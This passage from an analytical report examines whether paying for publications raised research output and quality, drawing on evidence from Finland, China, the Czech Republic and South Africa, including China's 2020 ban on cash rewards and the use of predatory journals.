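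Even if the incentives caused the increase in submissions, that would be weak evidence that they increased the volume of research. A scientist who has finished a paper can send it to *Science* before trying a less selective journal, which adds a submission without adding a paper. When the authors replaced research spending in their model with each country's total number of publications, and kept the controls for collaboration and editors, the increase in submissions associated with cash bonuses fell from 46% to 28%, and the increase associated with career incentives disappeared.

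The journal Science publishes about the same number of articles every year, so one country can publish more papers there only if others publish fewer. A 34% increase in published papers from Germany and Spain would show that they competed better for space in the journal, but not that the world produced more outstanding research.

### Finland's bonuses and other recent studies

The evidence from these countries that paying individual researchers raises the number of papers is therefore weak. Spanish researchers published more after 1989 whether or not they could earn the supplement, and Turkish output kept growing as the payments reached a shrinking share of articles. The main evidence in favour is the Turkish study of the newer allowance, but that allowance covered academics throughout the country, so there was no obvious comparison group. These findings do not show that payment has no effect,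 because the Turkish bonuses were small and neither the Spanish nor the Turkish tests were precise enough to rule out a moderate effect.

Comparing universities within the same country could give better evidence, and *Publishing for pay*, prepared for a conference in April 2026, does this for Finland. The Finnish government has based part of university funding on publications for more than a decade, and in 2023 it distributed just under 280 million euros this way, or 14% of the total. Like Norway, Finland rates outlets by level, with the Finnish levels running from 0 to 3. Two universities, called Alpha and Beta in the study, have also paid staff salary bonuses for publications since 2017.

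The researchers compare Alpha and Beta with a third university, Gamma, using the number of articles at levels 2 and 3 from 2015 to 2024. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at Gamma from the change at the universities that pay bonuses. This removes any lasting difference between the universities, as well as anything that affected all three equally.

The study draws on the economist Bruno Frey's theory of motivation crowding, not on Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about competing tasks. In Frey's theory, payment can weaken a person's own interest in the work. Researchers may put in less effort if they see a bonus as an attempt to control them, and more if they see it as support. The same sum could therefore raise output in one department and lower it in another.

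The researchers describe the evidence on individuals as "scarce and mixed". Among the studies they cite, Demir (2018), who wrote the study of Turkey's newer allowance, and Bautista-Puig and colleagues (2021) found that bonuses raised output, while Munrow and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. The researchers' own early results show some change in articles at levels 2 and 3, mostly within particular disciplines rather than across whole universities. These results are provisional because the researchers had not finished their statistical models when they submitted the proposal in August 2025.

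The design has weaknesses that a finished model would not remove. Only two years of data precede the bonuses, which is too few to check whether the three universities were on parallel trends. The outcome is a count of articles in selective outlets, which does not measure whether other researchers cite them more. Gamma differs from Alpha and Beta in a second way, as the only Finnish university that does not divide its internal funds according to the national ratings. If those internal rules had a growing influence on researchers after 2017, the comparison would attribute that effect to the bonuses. Every other university in Finland would be a closer match, because each follows the national ratings internally but pays no bonuses.

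## China's cash rewards for papers

Tonta thought that Turkey's payments, about 130 dollars per author, were too small to influence most researchers. Chinese universities paid far more. From about 1990 until the government intervened in 2020, they gave researchers cash for papers in the Web of Science, the group of databases that includes the Science Citation Index. If cash bonuses raise output anywhere, the effect should be visible in China.

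The physics department at Nanjing University was the first in China to pay cash rewards for papers. It paid 25 dollars per paper initially and between 60 and 120 dollars by the mid-1990s. Nanjing led Chinese universities in Web of Science papers for seven years in a row during the 1990s, and others copied its scheme. Each university wrote its own rules in internal documents, and some kept them confidential to avoid competition.

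Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 documents setting out cash rewards for papers at 100 universities, issued between 1999 and 2016. The rewards for a single paper ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars. The sample is not random, because the researchers found most of the documents on university websites. It includes 25 of the 39 universities in the government's top funding programme (tier 1), 33 of the 73 in a second programme (tier 2), and 42 of the 1,124 others (tier 3). The sampled tier 3 universities published more than the tier as a whole, averaging 290 international papers each in 2014 against 136. The study covers only natural science, engineering and medicine.

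### How universities priced a paper

The 168 policies set the reward in four ways, and some combined more than one:

- The same amount for every Web of Science paper (31 policies)
- An amount based on the journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent papers receive (49)
- An amount based on the journal's rank within its field (99)
- An amount based on the citations the paper itself received (15)

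Flat payments and payments by impact factor were common in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Universities began moving to payment by rank around 2005, and it was the dominant method from 2013.

Nautilus' *Fame is Fortune in Sino-science* (2013) gives one formula, from an anonymous specialist in science evaluation, that set the reward at 10,000 yuan multiplied by one plus the journal's impact factor. With the five-year impact factors and exchange rate that Quan and colleagues use, a paper in *Nature* (41.458) would earn about $63,700, one in *PLOS One* (3.535) about $6,800, and one in the library science journal *LIBRI* (0.469) about $2,200. Any indexed paper would earn at least 10,000 yuan, plus a premium that rises with the journal's impact factor.

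Impact factors depend heavily on the field. The *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* (JASIST) is a leading journal in its field, but its impact factor is only 2.762, so the formula would pay less for a paper there than for one in *PLOS One*, a large journal that covers all of science. Payment by rank avoids this by comparing journals only with others in their field. Most universities used a ranking by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which divides the journals in each field into four unequal groups: the top 5% (group 1), the next 15% (group 2), the next 30% (group 3), and the bottom half (group 4). *PLOS One* is in the top quartile when journals are divided into equal quarters, but in group 3 of this ranking.

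Quan and colleagues calculated the average reward that 40 universities with schemes in force since 2008 would have paid for a paper in each of several journals.

| Journal | Group | Average reward, 2008 (US$) | Average reward, 2016 (US$) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | 1 | 26,212 | 43,783 | +67% |
| *PNAS* | 1 | 3,156 | 3,513 | +11% |
| JASIST | 1 | 1,737 | 2,488 | +43% |
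| *Journal of Documentation* | 2 | 1,082 | 1,408 | +30% |
| *PLOS One* | 3 | 1,096 | 984 | −10% |
| *Library Hi Tech* | 3 | 781 | 783 | none |
| *LIBRI* | 4 | 650 | 484 | −26% |

A researcher might have time to write either one paper good enough for *PNAS* or four good enough for *PLOS One*. With a flat payment of 1,000 dollars per paper, the four weaker papers earn four times as much as the better one. At the average rates for 2016, which varied by journal, they still earn slightly more, at 3,936 dollars against 3,513. Ranked rewards remove the advantage of volume only if the gap between journal groups is wide enough, or if papers in the lowest groups earn nothing.

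Between 2008 and 2015, Zhejiang University, a tier 1 university, cut its reward for a paper in *PLOS One* from $600 to nothing and raised its reward for a paper in *Nature* from $30,000 to $45,000.

Less prestigious universities kept paying for volume. They also paid more for every kind of paper than elite universities, whose budgets were about twelve times as large.

| University tier | *PNAS*, 2016 (US$) | *PLOS One*, 2016 (US$) | *PNAS* reward divided by *PLOS One* reward |
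|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2,704 | 401 | 6.7 |
| Tier 2 | 4,113 | 783 | 5.3 |
| Tier 3 | 5,488 | 1,661 | 3.3 |

Tier 3 universities issued 60% of the flat-payment policies, while tiers 1 and 2 issued 14 of the 15 policies that paid by citations. Quan and colleagues suggest that elite universities already had enough indexed papers and could afford to pay for impact, while the others still needed both indexed papers and impact.

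These sums were large relative to professors' salaries. Quan and colleagues put the average professor's salary at about 8,600 dollars a year and a newly hired professor's basic salary at 3,100. At the average rewards for 2016, one paper in *PNAS* was worth more than a new professor's annual basic salary, and one in *Nature* was worth about five years of an average professor's salary. The comparison is rough because the salary figures come from a 2012 book, and salaries may have risen since. The salaries are also adjusted for China's lower prices while the rewards are not, which makes the rewards look smaller relative to salaries than they were.

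In 118 of the 168 policies, only the first author could claim the reward, so a Chinese first author could usually add colleagues without losing any money. Turkey split its payment among co-authors, so each additional author reduced the others' shares.

Quan and colleagues describe an extreme case, a professor at Heilongjiang University who published 279 papers in a single journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*. He kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them at a rate of about one paper a week. Between 2004 and 2009 he received more than half of all the rewards the university paid. Quan and colleagues present him as a researcher who pursued the reward at the expense of longer projects, and they do not accuse him of fraud. The other researchers at the university together earned less in rewards than he did, which suggests that the reward influenced them much less.

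### Whether the rewards raised output

Quan and colleagues call the reward policy successful because China's international output grew quickly, but they also state that they did not investigate whether rewards and publication numbers were correlated. The growth alone is weak evidence because spending on research and development grew faster. Between 1995 and 2013, the number of Chinese papers in the Web of Science rose almost 18-fold, from 13,134 to 232,070, while spending rose 34-fold, from 5.2 billion to 177.7 billion dollars. Spending per paper rose from about 400,000 to 770,000 dollars.

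This comparison cannot show that the rewards failed either. The spending figures include development work by companies, which produces few papers, and do not appear to be adjusted for inflation. Nobody knows how much output would have grown without the rewards.

China's paper output also grew for many other reasons. Li Tang, who studies science policy at Fudan University, listed several in Times Higher Education's *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'* (2022): the Science Citation Index was adding journals, more Chinese researchers had studied or worked abroad, and international collaboration was expanding. Universities also used indexed papers in their own funding applications and required them for promotion. Promotion may therefore have motivated some researchers more than cash did.

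Some of the growth also came from scientists switching journals. Universities paid almost only for Web of Science papers, so a scientist could earn a reward by sending an article to an English-language journal instead of a Chinese one. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, report that the number of papers in a database of more than 2,000 Chinese journals began to fall in 2010. In 2019 Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than nationally for the first time. This shift resembles the move to indexed journals that Butler noticed in Australia, but it cannot explain the growth before 2010, when the number of national papers was not yet falling.

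A few studies looked at individual universities. Quan and colleagues cite several Chinese case studies in which rewards increased researchers' motivation and their output of Web of Science papers. *Piece rates for professors* (Heywood, Wei and Ye, 2011) has the strongest design. It followed researchers over time at a major Chinese university that sharply raised its payment per article, and used difference-in-differences, as the Finnish study did. Research productivity rose by 50%, and all of the increase came from researchers who were already active.

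This is the clearest evidence in any of the countries so far that paying individuals raises output. The payment rose far more than any did in Turkey, which may explain why Heywood and colleagues could detect an effect and Tonta could not. The result also differs from Norway's, where much of the growth came from staff who had published little or nothing. A bonus may be most useful to people who already know how to get a paper accepted, whereas a Norwegian head of department could press everyone to publish something.

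The result comes from one university, though, and concerns productivity rather than citations, so it does not show whether the extra articles were weaker than the earlier ones. Franzoni and colleagues' estimates for cash bonuses, which relied mostly on China, were too imprecise to answer that question.

Comparing universities by the size of their rewards would misleadingly suggest that rewards reduce output. Tier 1 universities in the sample averaged 3,071 international papers in 2014 and paid the least per paper, while Tier 3 universities averaged 290 and paid the most. Universities with few papers probably offered more money to get them. A useful test would follow each university before and after it changed its rewards. Shu (2023), *Cash-per-publication policy in China's higher education institutions (1999—2016)*, published the 168 documents as a dataset that could be used for this.

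### Fraud and retractions

Critics blame the rewards for fraud as well as weak papers. Quan and colleagues mention plagiarism, fabricated results, ghostwritten articles and the sale of authorship. Shu and colleagues describe a shift from individual cases to paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that researchers had collected hundreds of papers by authors in China with apparently duplicated images and similar layouts. The researchers suspected that the papers were made to order to help buyers meet performance quotas.

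Quan and colleagues searched the Web of Science for corrections to papers by Chinese authors and found two in 1996 and 1,234 in 2016. Corrections grew far faster than papers did, but many corrections fix honest mistakes, and journals may also have become more willing to publish them.

Retractions are more relevant evidence, because a journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind it. Shu and colleagues counted 490 retracted Chinese papers in 2020, 24% of the world's 2,061. The United States had 122 and Iran 79. China's share of retractions has exceeded its share of papers every year since 2004. But they also report that China was publishing almost a quarter of the world's papers by then, so the excess in 2020 must have been small. China published 590,649 papers that year, which puts the 490 retractions at about eight per 10,000 papers. Only fakes that someone has caught are retracted,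 so the true number of fakes could be much higher.

These figures don't separate the effect of cash from that of other pressures to publish. Shu and colleagues report that indexed papers became mandatory for doctoral degrees, academic jobs, promotions and grants. A doctoral student who needs one paper to graduate has a strong reason to buy it even if the university offers no bonus. The researchers who collected the suspicious papers were also thinking of quotas. Connecting fraud with the rewards specifically would require comparing retraction rates at universities before and after they introduced cash payments, or between universities that paid different amounts. Quan and colleagues and Shu and colleagues make neither comparison.

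There is still good reason to suspect the rewards, because most policies based the amount on the journal, which a university knows as soon as the paper appears, while a retraction may follow years later. The 15 policies that paid by citations, often over three or five years, gave other scientists more time to notice a fake.

The rewards also gave publishers an incentive to run low-quality journals. Shu and colleagues say that Chinese researchers chose open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, mainly by whether the Web of Science indexed them, and that commercial publishers responded with journals that accepted papers quickly after little or no peer review. *China's SCI-indexed publications* (2020) lists the journals that published the most Chinese papers from 2010 to 2019. One of the top ten, a journal of experimental medicine from an American company, published 12,511 papers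 in those years, and 91% of them were Chinese. Such a journal may publish sound work, but its papers probably reached few readers outside China.

### How often other researchers cite Chinese papers

Chinese citation impact rose as output grew, whereas it should have stayed low if the rewards had mainly produced worthless papers. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) follows Chinese papers in Scopus, another citation database, from 2018 to 2025 and measures their impact by normalised citations, with 1 as the world average.

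| Measure | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Papers with no foreign co-author | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Average impact of papers with no foreign co-author | 0.85 | about 1.01 |

The study reports 54% growth in output, but by its own totals the number of papers rose by 117%. The 54% figure is the increase as a share of the 2025 total.

Papers written entirely within China are the better test here, because papers with foreign co-authors tend to attract more citations; their average impact was between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. The average for purely domestic papers rose while their number more than doubled, the opposite of the pattern people usually describe in Australia. The total impact of these domestic papers (number times average) rose from about 394,000 to 1,091,000, a 2.8-fold increase. The figures for the latest years are less certain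 because those papers have had little time to collect citations.

Part of the rise may reflect Chinese researchers citing one another. Some of that is unavoidable, because a country that publishes a quarter of the world's papers also writes a large share of the references. Home bias is the tendency to cite compatriots more than the country's share of papers would explain.

The simplest correction is to count only foreign citations, but this penalises large countries, whose researchers have more colleagues at home. A fairer one estimates how many citations a paper would have received if compatriots had cited it at the same rate as foreigners:

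corrected citations = foreign citations ÷ (1 − s),

where s is the country's share of the world's papers. Suppose a Chinese paper has ten citations, six of them from China, and China publishes 25% of the world's papers. The corrected figure is 4 ÷ 0.75, or 5.3. For a paper from a country with 2% of the world's papers and one domestic citation out of ten, it is 9 ÷ 0.98, or 9.2. Both papers have ten citations before the correction.

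The correction can also be too large, because Chinese researchers may cite Chinese papers when they work on the same problems, and foreign researchers may overlook good Chinese work. The corrected figure is therefore best treated as a low estimate of a paper's usefulness.

*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026), a study of the global citation network, finds that China's home bias is shrinking. If so, correcting for it would lower the level of China's impact but would not remove its growth. The study also scores papers on "disruption", which is meant to distinguish original ideas from work that consolidates existing knowledge. China has been steadily catching up with Western countries since 2000 on one version of this score, but still trails them on another version based on citations, though that gap is narrowing.

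Averages are a poor guide to the best work. *Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) compares the most-cited papers on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, from China, the United States and the European Union. China's output on graphene grew from 16,278 to 29,267 papers over the three periods the study covers, between 2015 and 2022. China appears to dominate the most-cited papers, clearly so compared with the European Union. Its lead over the United States is less certain, because the study counted citations only about three years after publication, a short time for judging research that opens a new direction. The study also covers only one topic, and a country that publishes more papers has more chances to produce a highly cited one.

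These figures count against the claim that China's rewards raised the volume of research but not its impact, although they do not show that the rewards improved Chinese research. Government funding, foreign training and collaboration were also growing, and each could have raised citations. The shift towards paying for papers in selective journals may have helped, especially at the elite universities that stopped paying for papers in the lower groups, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other changes.

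### The instructions of 2020

The government had already tried to reduce the importance of paper counts in 2018, when five national bodies told universities and institutes to stop relying on papers, titles, degrees and awards. Shu and colleagues saw no significant change. Pressure for change grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published findings on human-to-human transmission of the virus in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and many people in China were angry that local doctors had not heard about them first.

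In February 2020 the ministries issued two documents. One, *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2020), set out trial measures against judging research by papers alone. Evaluators of basic research would look at a limited number of "representative works", at least a third of them from Chinese journals. Scholars seeking national grants or awards could choose no more than five a year, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. A sixth paper in a year would therefore help only if it were better than one of the other five, whereas a publication count would credit it as much as the first.

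The ministry also limited spending on publication fees. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) reports that an academic committee had to approve any fee above 20,000 yuan, about 2,850 dollars, and that national project funds could not pay for papers in blacklisted journals. These limits could matter as much as the ban on rewards. Shu and colleagues estimate that Chinese institutions incurred about 165 million dollars in fees for 89,165 open-access papers in 2018, or about 1,850 dollars per paper. That is nearly twice the average reward for an article in *PLOS One*. They calculated that 66% to 94% of those papers would not count as high-quality publications eligible for reimbursement under the new policy.

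The education and science ministries jointly issued the second document, *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (2020). They wrote that universities had made the numbers of indexed papers, papers in high-impact journals and highly cited papers into goals in themselves, so they were objecting to citation measures as well as counts. According to a summary in Jining Medical University's *高教信息参考* (2020), it is "not appropriate" for universities to set paper targets for departments or individuals, which is weaker than a prohibition. The ministries were firmer on bonuses. Nature Index reported that institutions had to stop paying them, that research-intensive universities had until 31 July to revise their rules, and that those still rewarding indexed papers would lose funding for special projects.

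Zhang and Sivertsen (2020), in *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, supported the aims of the reform but doubted that universities could carry it out in a few months. The government wanted peer review to replace indicators but provided no shared criteria or national list of acceptable journals. They also warned that reviewers from a researcher's own university might favour their friends, a particular worry for young scientists who were used to being judged by foreign referees.

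Universities and local governments changed little at first. All 31 provincial governments responded within a year, but 15 only forwarded the ministries' documents. The other 16 issued documents that repeated the ministries' statements and offered no alternative to the old indicators. The education ministry kept using citation indicators to choose universities for its main funding programme. Fei Shu told Times Higher Education that senior officials had little incentive to press for reform because they had been promoted partly on paper counts and rankings.

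Shu and colleagues also say that some universities got around the ban by scoring each paper and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. This would be easy, since the ministries had prohibited only direct cash awards for individual papers. But Shu and colleagues cite a study by Quan and colleagues that appeared three years before the ban, so it cannot show how many universities did this afterwards.

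### Output since the ban

Futao Huang, who studies higher education at Hiroshima University, told Nature Index in 2020 that the new rules might reduce China's number of indexed papers. The number reached a record that year, but this is weak evidence of the ban's effect, because researchers had done most of the work before the July deadline. *The Securitization of Science* has more informative figures, which show that output more than doubled from 2018 to 2025 and that the average impact of purely domestic papers reached the world average only around 2024 or 2025.

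The growth could mean that cash had never been the main reason to publish, since promotions, degrees and grants still depended on papers. It could equally mean that universities kept paying under another name. The 50% increase that Heywood and colleagues found is some evidence for the second explanation, because researchers who had responded so strongly to a higher payment should have published less if it had disappeared. But that study covered a single university years earlier, when indexed papers were much rarer and a bonus may have had more influence.

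## Outputs that grew because they counted in the Czech Republic and South Africa

China's paper count rose for so many reasons at once that nobody has isolated the effect of the cash. Changes in particular kinds of output can be more informative. After the Czech government began to pay for conference papers, social scientists there published large numbers of them, although their fields had never valued them much. In South Africa, some researchers published in journals that did little or no reviewing but still earned their universities a subsidy. A bigger science budget would not obviously produce either result.

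### How Czech results became money

*Counting quality?* (Good, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2015) describes the Czech system as purely quantitative. A government council counted each institution's publications, patents, prototypes and other results, and these counts determined its institutional funding. The government wanted to keep personalities and politics out of the allocation. Critics called the system the "coffee grinder" because it worked so mechanically. According to Technopolis, a consultancy that later designed a replacement, the system covered all state-funded research organisations, not only universities.

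Institutions entered their results in a national register, and the council converted each result into points. Georgala and Radvan (2016) explain the rules for 2013–2015 in *The system of publication outputs evaluation in the Czech Republic* and give 2,500 crowns, a little over 100 dollars, as an example of a point's value. The table applies that value to the points available in the group of fields that includes law.

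| Output | Points | Value (crowns) |
|---|---|---|
| Article in an impact-factor journal (Web of Science) | 10–305 | 25,000–762,500 |
| Article in a journal indexed by Scopus | 10–305 | 25,000–762,500 |
| Article in a journal indexed by ERIH, a European humanities list | 10–30 | 25,000–75,000 |
| Article in another journal on the national list | 4 | 10,000 |
| Conference paper in indexed proceedings | 8–60 | 20,000–150,000 |
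| Scholarly book | 40 | 100,000 |

An article in a journal outside these lists earned nothing, however prestigious the journal. A book with as few as 50 pages of text earned as much as four of the lowest-scoring Scopus articles or ten articles in journals on the national list. Even the lowest-scoring conference paper earned twice as much as an article in a journal on the national list.

As safeguards, the rules required each book to have a reviewer from outside the author's institution and deducted points from institutions for misreporting. An institution could lose up to 60 points, worth 3,500 crowns each, for entering a textbook as a scholarly book. A university that entered a doubtful book stood to gain 100,000 crowns or lose as much as 210,000. At the maximum penalty, it would come out ahead on average only if the book had at least a 68% chance of passing. But the penalty was for entering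 the wrong type of work, so a dull monograph that met the formal requirements still earned points.

By then the council also had panels judging some of the outputs, including the few that each faculty put forward as its best. Georgala and Radvan still thought quantity counted for more than quality. They added that faculty managers used the points to judge individual authors, as managers did in Norway.

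### Books from the authors' own universities

Broz and Stöckelová (2018), in *The culture of orphaned texts*, studied Czech books in the social sciences and humanities from 2004, when the government introduced performance-based evaluation. They used the national register, policy documents, interviews with evaluators, and their own experience as researchers and assessors. They found that the number of books had risen considerably and attributed the rise to pressure to produce. More authors published with their own institutions. Others used low-quality foreign presses, a practice Broz and Stöckelová call "fake internationalisation". They also describe a culture of "orphaned" books that have no readers.

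Czech universities became some of the country's largest publishers. Stöckelová and Vostal report in *Texty bez čtenářů, aneb, Horečná nehybnost vědy* ("Texts without readers, or the feverish immobility of science") that Palacký University in Olomouc published almost 500 titles in 2013, the second most of any Czech publisher. Charles University ranked fifth with about 360 and Masaryk University seventh with 310. They write that it was not unusual for an academic in these fields to produce five or six articles and one or two books a year to keep a job or earn a reasonable salary.

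A publisher's total is weak evidence of how many of its books were published because of the points. These totals probably include textbooks, which earned none. The presses' more recent output is only a rough check, because they may count titles differently. Palacký University Press now reports about 300 publications a year, well below the 2013 figure, which is consistent with points having inflated it. But Masaryk University Press still publishes over 300 scholarly books a year, about as many as in 2013. It says every manuscript goes through rigorous peer review, so a book published by an author's own university isn't necessarily weak.

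### Conference papers in the social sciences

Vanecek and Pecha (2020), in *Fast growth of the number of proceedings papers in atypical fields*, compared the output of 11 European countries in the Web of Science from 2000 to 2015. Czech output more than tripled. Articles increased 2.6-fold, while papers in published conference proceedings increased eightfold. By 2013–15 almost a third of Czech papers were proceedings papers, a much higher share than in any of the other countries.

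These figures imply that proceedings papers made up about 14% of Czech output in 2000. For every 100 papers published that year, proceedings papers would have grown from 14 to 112 by 2015, and other papers from 86 to about 224. On this estimate, proceedings papers supplied about two fifths of the total growth.

The number of proceedings papers grew fastest in 17 social science fields, where researchers do not usually think highly of them. Vanecek and Pecha attribute this to the points system, because proceedings papers earned about as many points as journal articles and a large part of institutional funding depended on the results. The strategy worked, as university funding in these fields then grew faster than in others.

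Proceedings papers generally receive far fewer citations than articles, so the shift would lower average impact even if every article were as good as before. If each proceedings paper received one citation and every other paper five, then with the mix estimated above, average citations per paper would fall from 4.4 to 3.7, while total citations would almost triple.

Some researchers who took the quick points for conference papers may also have given up stronger articles later. In the commentary *Conference Publishing*, Machek, a professor at the Prague University of Economics and Business, points out that conferences have fixed dates and usually allow only one round of review. Their papers are often only six to eight pages long, too short to fully explain theory, methods and results. Once the full text has appeared in proceedings, a good journal will almost certainly refuse it as a duplicate.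 Losing the stronger article is the harm that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when a paid task competes with an unpaid one.

### Why an odd change is stronger evidence

Most of the other causes of a rising total, such as more staff or a larger database, should raise articles and proceedings papers together. They do not explain why proceedings papers grew three times as much as articles, why this happened in fields where proceedings papers carry little prestige, or why the Czech share was so much higher than in the other countries. The points explain all three. Articles serve as a rough control group because the same scientists wrote them under the same budgets.

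A surge in one type of output can be much stronger evidence that the formula changed behaviour than growth in total output, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the formula changed behaviour. Total output might have a 90% chance of tripling if the formula worked and a 60% chance if it did not, since other causes could also triple it. Seeing it triple would then raise the reader's confidence to only 60%. A surge of conference papers in the social sciences might have a 50% chance of happening if the formula worked and a 5% chance if it did not. Seeing that surge instead would raise the reader's confidence to 91%.

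The argument is weaker if researchers search through many kinds of output and report whichever grew most, because something odd will turn up by chance. It is stronger when researchers can tell from the rules what to look for, as they could in the Czech Republic, where the rules gave similar points to work that takes very different amounts of effort.

Some other cause may still favour the unusual type of output. For example, a database might begin indexing more local conferences, or cheap travel might make conferences more attractive. The comparison with other countries accounts for changes that affected all of Europe, but not for those specific to the Czech Republic.

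The timing is also uncertain. *The effect of performance-based research funding on output of R&D results* dates performance-based funding to 2008, but found that growth in almost every type of result had sped up in 2005 or 2006. Institutions may have been reacting to the evaluation that began in 2004, expecting money to follow. But faster growth in almost every type of result at once also looks like a general expansion of Czech research, so it is poor evidence that the payments raised total output.

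An odd change in outputs cannot show how much additional research a payment produced either. Some of the new proceedings papers may have come from talks that researchers would otherwise have given without publishing, which would raise the count without any additional research. Others may have replaced journal articles, in which case the count may not rise at all.

According to Cidlinska and Linkova, the Czech Academy of Sciences divided money among its research institutes using its own performance formula, not the national points. Comparing its social scientists with those at universities could therefore help show whether the points drove the growth in proceedings papers. If they did, social scientists at the Academy should have published fewer of these papers.

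### What replaced the coffee grinder

Technopolis, a consultancy, says the old Czech system led to gaming and erratic outcomes and took a one-size-fits-all approach. The Czech education ministry had commissioned it to design a replacement, so it had some interest in finding fault with the old system. Technopolis based its design, presented in *Reform of the research assessment and institutional funding system* (2015), on a review of other countries' systems, consultation with researchers and a small pilot.

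The Czech government approved a new methodology in February 2017. Its *Definitions of Types of Results* (2017), an appendix that took effect in 2018, revised the definitions of what institutions could report, but a book still needed at least 50 pages and an outside reviewer, and a conference paper still needed a place in a major index. These requirements are easy to meet, but evaluators no longer just add up results. The government's *Methodology for Evaluating Research Organisations in the University Sector* also has them assess a university's social relevance and viability.

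Czech researchers kept publishing conference papers after the papers stopped earning points. Machek found that Czech authors ranked seventh in the world for proceedings papers in business and economics in 2022–2024, one place ahead of India. He thinks they continued out of habit. Universities had also included conference papers in their own rules, and his university counted them until recently when appointing professors.

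Machek's faculty has stopped rewarding papers in indexed proceedings and cancelled its own conference. It pays instead for travel to prestigious conferences, which typically do not publish full papers. Machek reports that the faculty is publishing fewer conference papers and has had more success in leading journals. This fits the idea that conference papers and journal articles compete for researchers' time, though he gives no figures and is describing his own faculty's policy.

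### South Africa's subsidy

South Africa's Department of Higher Education and Training pays universities for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science, a social science index called IBSS, or the department's own list of accredited journals. Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*, put the subsidy at about 100,000 rand per paper, or roughly 7,500 dollars at the time. This was far more than the A$3,307 that an Australian university earned per publication in 2002.

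The subsidy goes to the university, but some universities pass part of it to the authors as pay or research funds. It can therefore work as a funding formula at one university and more like a cash bonus at another.

South Africa's subsidy depends on whether the journal is on the list, not on the quality of the paper, so a university could earn the full amount for an article in the weakest listed journal. Norway also admitted journals to its list one by one, but paid three times as much for an article in a leading journal.

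Mouton and Valentine call the subsidy the major driver of a huge increase in South African output since 2005. The 2008 chapter they cite in support can cover only the first years of that increase. As in Australia, the subsidy applied to every university at once, so the growth could have had other causes.

### Counting papers in predatory journals

Predatory journals charge authors a fee and do little or no review, so they profit from accepting as many papers as possible. The research in them may be genuine, unlike the fake papers that Chinese paper mills sell. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado, listed journals and publishers he considered predatory on a website that he closed in January 2017.

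Mouton and Valentine compared Beall's lists with a database of 116,373 papers that South African universities had submitted for subsidy between 2005 and 2014. They found 4,245 papers in 57 of the listed journals. Because critics had disputed some of Beall's judgements, they assessed each journal again, using his reports from authors, published investigations and their own inspection. In that inspection they looked for three signs:

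- False or incomplete information about the editorial board
- False claims about indexing or impact factors
- A rapid increase in the number of papers

The researchers usually required at least two warning signs, so a sloppy list of editors was not enough by itself, but they treated a false impact factor as deliberate deception. Two of the journals listed board members who had died, one of them in 2003.

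| Verdict | Papers | Share of all subsidised papers |
|---|---|---|
| Probably predatory (strong evidence) | 2,891 | 2.5% |
| Possibly predatory (weak evidence) | 1,015 | 0.9% |
| Not predatory | 274 | 0.2% |
| Insufficient evidence | 65 | 0.1% |

This leaves 3,906 papers, or 3.4% of the total. Most of the papers they cleared were in the *International Journal of Electrochemical Science*, which they thought Beall had listed by mistake. Their abstract gives 4,246 papers, roughly the figure before these exclusions.

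In seven of the probably predatory journals that South Africans used most, the number of South African papers rose from 111 in 2010 to 572 in 2014. This growth is slightly less striking than it looks, because Mouton and Valentine used rapid growth as one sign that a journal was predatory, so their selection favours expanding journals. Predatory publishing also grew about eightfold worldwide over the same period, from about 53,000 articles to 420,000, as Shen and Björk estimated in 2015. South Africa's fivefold rise could therefore have happened without a subsidy, although the two figures cover different sets of journals.

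Other evidence links the papers more directly to the rules. They were concentrated in the humanities, social sciences, economics and management, and most of the suspect journals had entered the system through IBSS, which did not require a record of citations. The *African Journal of Business Management* published 13,579 pages in 2011, up from 243 in 2007, and reportedly accepted papers recommended by reviewers whom the authors had invented. The Web of Science dropped it in February 2012. The number of South African papers in the journal fell from 214 that year to 26 in 2013 and none in 2014.

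That fall is not a clean test of the subsidy, because the database contains only papers that universities submitted for payment. If researchers had kept publishing in the journal after it was removed from the list, their papers would still have disappeared from the data. Similarly, a sudden rise could reflect a journal's recent addition to a list rather than an increase in papers published.

Universities differed greatly, although all could claim the same subsidy. The table counts papers in both probably and possibly predatory journals.

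| University | Papers | Share of its subsidised papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mangosuthu University of Technology | 35 | 25.9% |
| Fort Hare | 380 | 25.4% |
| Walter Sisulu | 119 | 25.1% |
| University of South Africa | 590 | 7.5% |
| Pretoria | 182 | 1.2% |
| Stellenbosch | 146 | 1.0% |
| Cape Town | 44 | 0.3% |

The subsidy alone cannot explain a gap of this size. The established research universities had fewer such papers, partly because they publish more in medicine and the natural sciences and were more likely to warn their staff. Mouton and Valentine stress that many authors did not know what these journals were, and that senior colleagues often advised young researchers to use them. Some authors were therefore victims of the journals, even if their universities profited from the papers.

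In a narrower study, *Do not feed the predators*, De Jager, De Kock and Van der Spuy (2017) found the problem continuing. They collected 728 papers that South African authors published from 2013 to mid-2016 in just five journals popular in economics and management. They relied on Beall's list, so their count may include papers from some journals that closer inspection would clear.

### The department's response

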